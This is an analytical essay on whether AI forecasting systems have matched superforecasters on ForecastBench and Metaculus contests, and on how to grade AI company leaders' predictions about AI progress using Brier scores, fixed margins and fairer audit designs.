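In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually call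 a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

The projection was for the date when AI's score would equal the human score. A system can become indistinguishable from superforecasters well before that, while it is still behind, and the test is easier to pass with less data. If s is the standard error of the gap and AI improves by r a year, a system on the trend line typically passes this many years early:

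1.645 × s / r

With r at 0.016, some illustrative standard errors give:

| Number of questions | Standard error | Largest gap that passes | Time before scores are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.010 | 0.016 | 12 months |
| 4n | 0.005 | 0.008 | 6 months |
| 16n | 0.0025 | 0.004 | 3 months |

An evaluator who asked a sixteenth as many questions would therefore announce parity about nine months earlier.

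The evidence for parity is considerably stronger for Cassi than for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, and the data can't rule out a gap as large as 2.7. Cassi's gap is about 0.2 standard errors, and the data can't rule out one as large as about 1.9.

Testing many systems makes a lucky result more likely. ForecastBench had tested 527 entries by August. If 20 systems were all truly one standard error worse than the superforecasters, and their luck were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one ranked above the superforecasters. Real entries answer many of the same questions, which lowers that figure, but some early successes did disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March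 2026, and three had dropped below them by April.

Whether the projection has been fulfilled also depends on the kind of system it was about. The October projection was based mainly on models with basic prompts and no access to news. Cassi's entry searches for information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning behind them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of research by Metaculus, estimates that good additions of this kind are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. If the projection was about models on their own, July 2026 may have been too early to count it as fulfilled.

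### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in when AI will match them. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July report, makes several objections that outsiders can check.

The main objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from 2024 and cover questions the newer systems never answered. The institute adjusts scores because nobody could otherwise fairly compare forecasters who answered different questions, but it accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Dominus tested one possible bias in the market half of the benchmark. Forecasters tend to do better against the market when the market is unsure, so the mix of questions could favour one side. Correcting for this moved the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

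The small number of human forecasts is a bigger problem. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, so the 95% interval for their score on those questions is wide, from −0.035 to −0.002. Cassi's score of −0.022 is well inside that interval. The July report highlighted that Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, but this is not good evidence that Cassi is better at them.

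A forecaster's score can change even without new forecasts. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts in that time. Dominus traced the fall to the constant in the adjustment, which rose as harder questions resolved. Comparing the human score from April with an AI score from August would therefore be a mistake.

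Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" is an overstatement, because Karger and colleagues describe a discussion stage. But the questions averaged only eight forecasters each, whereas Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16, and nobody could revise a forecast as news arrived over the following months. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post objected that the benchmark was unfair to AI, because it compared a single model with the median of a group. That objection doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

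Another complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. However, Dominus found that the superforecasters also saw market prices and cited them in their reasoning. By Dominus's calculation, submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, against 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi, so copying alone can't explain Cassi's result. Copying may explain many other results, since three-quarters of the leaderboard scored no better than a copier would.

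Good Judgment cites superforecasters' record on US interest rates as evidence that they still have an advantage. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.006 worse.

### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus runs contests that avoid most of these problems. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

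For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the latest contest. The interval in the last row is estimated from that row's p-value of 0.935.

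| Contest | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros were winning "by a large margin". That was true of the contests up to mid-2025, but the 2026 results don't support it. Those results are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's because both sides answered the same questions at about the same time. The Pros still have a slight lead, and in the summer four of the ten beat every individual bot. The questions resolve within months, so the contests don't test long-range forecasting.

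The table also shows that "statistically indistinguishable" is a weak criterion. The bots met it at the end of 2024, then clearly lost the next two contests.

An AI system that matches good human forecasters in general isn't necessarily good at forecasting AI, a subject on which superforecasters did poorly in the XPT. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

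### Fixing the test in advance

ForecastBench's results support several dates for parity, depending on the definition:

| Definition of parity | When AI met it |
|---|---|
| Some model ranks above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard | March 2026 |
| AI matches superforecasters on data questions | May 2026 |
| AI ranks above superforecasters on market questions | June 2026 |
| AI is statistically indistinguishable overall | July 2026 report |
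| AI has a better overall score | Not by the July report |

With so many definitions, people can choose one after seeing the results. The institute wrote that its results were more consistent with parity than with superiority. By November, Alexander was citing them as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance".

Under a better criterion, the evaluator fixes a margin and the number of questions in advance, and the data must rule out a deficit larger than the margin. If Metaculus had set a margin of 5 points, the bots would have passed in the spring but failed in the summer. They scored better in the summer but would have failed because the interval was wider.

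For Brier scores, a margin of 0.02 would be too generous, because it equals the whole gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. With a margin of 0.01 and the standard deviation of 0.15 used earlier for question-by-question differences, a system exactly as good as the superforecasters needs about 1,400 independent questions to have an 80% chance of passing. The 200 questions from 2024 would be enough only for a margin of about 0.026. A suitable question might read:

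> Will an AI system match superforecasters by 31 December 2027? The developer must name the system before the test begins. The system and a panel of at least 16 superforecasters will answer the same 1,400 questions by the same deadlines. Panel members may confer and use AI tools. The answer is yes if the data rule out, at the one-sided 95% level, that the system's Brier score is worse than the panel median's by 0.01 or more.

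The rule about AI tools is necessary because AI also helps people forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which an AI assistant made people 24% to 28% more accurate, so a panel with such tools would be harder to match than the one from 2024.

In July the institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. New human forecasts would remove the objection about the old baseline. But to settle whether AI has reached parity, the institute would also have to publish the margin and the list of eligible systems before the questions resolve.

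## Statements by AI company leaders and the scorecards that grade them

Although the projection of parity on ForecastBench had a date, an interval and public data, it was hard to score because nobody had defined what would count as success. Company leaders usually make predictions in a sentence or two of an interview or blog post, so an evaluator has to supply far more of the detail needed to score them. Evaluators fill these gaps differently, which is a large part of why the leaders were only slightly too optimistic according to one audit, while most of the predictions graded in another failed.

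### Ninety percent of which code?

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript, 2025).

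The first prediction has a threshold and a deadline, 10 September 2025, but Amodei gave no probability and named no one to judge whether it came true. He also did not say whose code he meant, so the percentage has no defined denominator. The Information later reported it as a prediction about "90% of all code", though he had not said "all".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* investigated the claim a little over seven months after he made it. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. Its estimates fill most of this table:

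| Whose code | Share written by AI | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole software industry | About 25% at Google in late 2024, 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025 | No |
| All code merged into Anthropic's shared codebases | About 50% in October 2025 | No |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams in October 2025 | Probably |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that staff ran once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Unclear |

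The figures for Google and Microsoft come from the website AI Productivity. They predate the deadline, but a rise of 60 points in the last two or three months is implausible.

Amodei used two of these readings in one conversation. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that within Anthropic the prediction was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". That qualification, which journalists mostly left out, moves the claim from the second row of the table to the third and changes the verdict.

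A version that anyone could have scored might read:

> Will AI have written at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebases between 10 August and 10 September 2025? A line counts if an AI system generated it and no person rewrote it before the merge. Unmerged scripts and code generated as training data do not count. Anthropic will publish the count by 31 October, and an outside auditor with access to the records will check it. The forecast probability is 65%.

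Redwood Research derived the 65% from "three to six months", which it took to mean a median of four and a half months. The question resolves no, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42. If the question had been whether any team reached 90%, it would probably have resolved yes, and the same forecast would have scored 0.12. The post's author had expected a no and estimated a lead over Amodei of slightly more than one bit, where one bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened.

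Redwood then expected the AI-written share of merged code to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the statement, or by June 2026 at the latest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. If the share was still below 90% in May, the corrected estimate was also close to being too early.

Even a clear yes would have meant less than it sounds. Redwood guessed that engineers would work less than twice as fast with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic has since published other measures that give quite different impressions. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's figure for September 2026, four months after the 80% figure for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*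 reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. For the same figure, The Next Web gives the baseline as 2024, and Fortune (2026) gives it as the period before 2025.

Some newer predictions repeat the original problem. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that leading engineers had stopped writing code themselves. According to Fortune (2026), one of them, Anthropic's Boris Cherny, expected most of the industry to see similar figures "in the coming months", which sets no deadline.

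### "May", "probably" and "for sure"

Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year. He added that they might make a real difference to what companies produce.

Read literally, this prediction requires only a few agents and two companies. If AI wrote half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025, one company had arguably qualified already. A stricter reader would look for an effect across the economy. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. That is more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, but still a small share, and the assistance need not have come from agents.

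Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly scorecard, grades this prediction "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". This time he gave a definition, "smarter than any human at anything".

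"Anything" in the definition can mean at least one thing or everything. On the first reading, a chess computer met the definition in the 1990s. On the second, METR's November results are evidence that it has not been met, because the models METR tested did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The deadline is 31 December 2026.

None of these statements includes a numerical probability, so the table assumes 30% for "may", 70% for "probably" and 99% for "for sure". For Amodei, it uses Redwood's 65%.

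| Statement | Assumed probability | Brier score if it failed | Brier score if it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of code within six months | 65% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Altman, agents in 2025 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Musk, by the end of 2025 | 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Musk, by the end of 2026 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.00 |

A scorecard that counts hits and misses would treat the first three as equal failures, though Altman committed himself to much less than the other two. Their average Brier score is 0.33 if all three failed, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. If a lenient judge decided that Altman's agents had arrived, the leaders' hit rate would rise from zero to one in three, but their average Brier score would worsen to 0.47, because "may" expresses a low probability for an event judged to have happened.

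### A prediction that is still open

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It described these systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research examined this prediction in a separate post and proposed a way to settle it. The prediction would be clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of three things:

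- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help
- do the same for the remote work in most scientific fields, at any one company or laboratory
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The proposal gives no verdict if AI can do the first but not the third, which is a quite plausible outcome.

Anthropic's prediction also lacks a probability. Its wording ranges from "expect" to "could", and Redwood assumed about 50%. Amodei came closer to giving a number that month at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said he expected AI of this kind in two, three or maybe four years and put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". If the chance is the same every year, a 75% chance within four years implies a 50% chance within two, so his confidence can be consistent with the company's date.

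Redwood's author gave the prediction a 6% chance. If it fails, that forecast scores 0.004 and Anthropic's assumed 50% scores 0.25. If it succeeds, the scores are 0.88 and 0.25. A failure in 2027 would therefore be some evidence for the 6% forecast, but a forecaster who says 50% should expect half of such predictions to fail.

Redwood also worked backwards from Anthropic's prediction to what should happen earlier if it were right. Research engineers would be working about five times as fast by September 2026, and AI would fully automate their work by December. Redwood knew of no intermediate predictions that Anthropic had published. Such predictions would have let outsiders check Anthropic's view a year sooner.

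Some statements cannot be turned into testable forecasts. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of today's economic tasks "in the not very distant future". Despite the precise-looking percentages, no outcome could prove this statement wrong, because it claims only that he could imagine it.

### One hit in five

Todd's October 2026 review compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were too optimistic, though "only a little". Todd's rule of thumb is that things leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

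A month earlier, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had counted one hit among five settled predictions. The misses were by Amodei, Musk, Altman and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The hit was a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

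Only three of the five speakers run AI companies, so "one in five" isn't a hit rate for company leaders. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, it would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

The website logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions, so they are not a random sample. Bold claims attract attention, and those with short deadlines usually fail. Taylor admits to a similar selection effect, since people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI soon. Only one of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded was fully correct, and it came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic.

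Taylor also lists statements about later years, and three of them show how easily a different choice would change the result:

- OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. That was too slow, given the mathematics that AI had solved by late 2026, but a cautious forecast is unlikely to be among the loudest.
- Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work alone for eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's estimates make this a hit at a 50% success rate and a miss at 80%.
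- Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year. Todd credits Schmidt with being one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and dates the forecast to July 2025. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that Todd cites came in September 2026, so a strict judge could call it two months late.

The AI Forecast Ledger's list has also changed, from 12 claims in the 15 August issue to 11 in the 4 September issue, with an unresolved claim about AI agents earning revenue removed. Nothing suggests that anyone removed it to improve the numbers, but readers can interpret a hit rate only if they know which predictions could have been counted.

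The website publishes its criteria and archives its evidence, which makes errors easy to find. Hinton said that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The website instead grades him on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists grew by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, so his advice to stop training them was bad, but that doesn't settle whether AI read scans better. The September issue also cites growth of 25.7%, but that is a projection for 2023 to 2055, so it can't show what had happened by 2021.

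Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdicts. The label "verified blind" suggests that neither sees the original verdict or the other's answers. One weakness is that Grok comes from a company Musk founded. The larger one is that a checker that accepts the written criterion can agree with the verdict even when the criterion doesn't match what the speaker predicted.

### Late or wrong

Suppose a leader predicts that five things will happen within six months, and they happen after 7, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months. All five are misses under the AI Forecast Ledger's method, but the leader did pretty well under Todd's rule. The average delay is 6.2 months. Readers need that number as well as the hit rate, because it distinguishes this leader from one whose predictions never come true.

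How much lateness matters depends on what the forecast is for. A six-month error can do a lot of harm to a company deciding whether to hire programmers this year, but may hardly matter to a government preparing for a large change in the labour market.

Todd's rule is also less reassuring for longer-range predictions. If predictions take up to three times as long as stated, one made six months ahead will be at most a year late, but Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI, made about two years ahead, could come true as late as 2031. If leaders are instead up to a year late at any range, the latest date would be early 2028. Six-month predictions can't show which pattern is right. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but a two-year delay would double the wait for something forecast two years ahead.

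An average delay can also mislead because it covers only predictions that have come true. On the strict reading, Musk's prediction for 2025 is now 11 months late and has still not come true. Leaving it out until it does would make leaders look more punctual than they are, so an auditor should record the delay as "at least 11 months".

Hit-or-miss grading can be too harsh even when the speaker gives a probability. Taylor graded as false a forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model had a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The forecast's Brier score is 0.36, which is poor but far from the worst possible score of 1, and AI solved such a problem the following year. The grading can also be too generous, because people can sensibly bet on something they consider unlikely if the odds are good. If Yudkowsky had put the chance of Olympiad gold at 20%, the one hit on the AI Forecast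 Ledger's list would have a Brier score of 0.64.

If all five settled predictions had carried a 30% probability, at most one would come true about 53% of the time. At 70%, that would happen only 3% of the time. The same count can therefore come from well-calibrated forecasters or badly overconfident ones.

### Todd's own record

Todd also graded his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published informal figures for the end of 2026, and he judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He made formal forecasts after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025. By his count, three outcomes fell inside his ranges, and two of his forecasts, both for benchmarks, were much too low.

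Two of the three forecasts Todd counts as successes haven't resolved. They concern time horizons and the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026, and Todd thinks his median revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. The two misses are final because record benchmark scores can't go down. If Todd counted only settled forecasts, as the AI Forecast Ledger does, his success rate would drop from three in five to one in three. His count also omits the 7% chance he gave to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

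Three out of five is weak evidence about calibration in any case. If the ranges were meant to hold 80% of outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer inside about a quarter of the time. Both benchmark forecasts and the Millennium forecast were wrong in the same direction, which is more informative, although all three concern mathematics or programming, which advanced together.

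Todd openly acknowledges these errors and explains that he had often placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster trend since 2024. However, his March 2025 article argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so it is easier for him to admit that his forecasts were too slow than it would be to admit that they were too fast.

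### Marketing, warnings and plans

Many researchers see leaders' claims about AGI as marketing, according to a March 2025 Fortune report, which adds that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This incentive is a good reason to expect a bias towards fast progress, and an even better reason to want independent checks of figures that only the company can measure, such as the share of its code that AI writes. But it can't show that a particular prediction is wrong. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and members of the public, who mostly had no commercial stake, made larger errors than the leaders did.

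One reply is that these statements are warnings. Amodei made his prediction about code while answering a question about jobs, just after saying that he had "a fair amount of concern". Fortune reports that Anthropic published the 80% figure in June 2026 in a post warning that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. The post urged an industry-wide pause. At the time, the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public. The figure could be both good news for investors and a warning to the public.

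It can be right to warn people about a danger that has only a 10% chance of happening. The danger won't occur after nine out of ten such warnings, so it would be unfair to count those as failed predictions. Stating the probability would avoid this problem. Amodei, however, said "I think we'll be there", and later defended the prediction as true. A speaker who takes credit for a statement when it seems to have come true can't fairly call it only a warning if it turns out to be wrong.

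Another reply is that leaders are describing plans. Altman's company was building agents, so he knew more than outsiders about when they would appear and could partly control the timing. An auditor could score his statement about timing against OpenAI's record of meeting its own schedules. But whether agents change other companies' output depends on customers, so a statement about that is a forecast.

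### Designing a fairer audit

Some scorecards solve one of these problems but not another. Boys Who Cried AI lists only failed and open predictions, so its hit rate is zero by construction. The State of AI Report grades every forecast it has made since 2018. Of 59 forecasts, 53% were hits, or 66% with partial credit, but the forecasters graded themselves. In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Magnus, 2026), a writer's own AI assistant grades his predictions. The assistant searched more than 3,000 posts and disclosed the conflict of interest, but disclosure doesn't make it an independent judge.

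An audit of company leaders could combine the strengths of these attempts:

1. Choose the speakers by office, for example everyone who is chief executive of one of six named AI companies on a set date.
2. Name the sources in advance, such as company blogs, official testimony and full interview transcripts, and collect every prediction in them, including cautious ones.
3. Turn each prediction into a question before the outcome is known, and ask the speaker to confirm the wording and give a probability. If the speaker doesn't answer, use a published table that converts words such as "may" and "probably" into numbers.
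4. Appoint judges who have no stake in the companies and no public forecast of their own to defend.
5. Publish the Brier score, the delay for each prediction and the score of a simple baseline, with unfulfilled predictions marked as late by at least the time that has passed.

The baseline should be harder to beat than a coin toss. Someone who gave every dramatic six-month prediction a 10% chance would score 0.01 on each one that failed, compared with 0.42 for Amodei's.

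An audit can also discourage leaders from making specific predictions. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* excludes vague aspirations and notes unfalsifiable predictions without scoring them. That is reasonable for a list of verdicts, but it means a leader can avoid every miss by never being specific. Redwood worried that its own criticism of Amodei would discourage precise predictions, and promised to praise chief executives who make them. An auditor could encourage precision more directly by publishing, beside each leader's score, how many of their predictions were too vague to grade.
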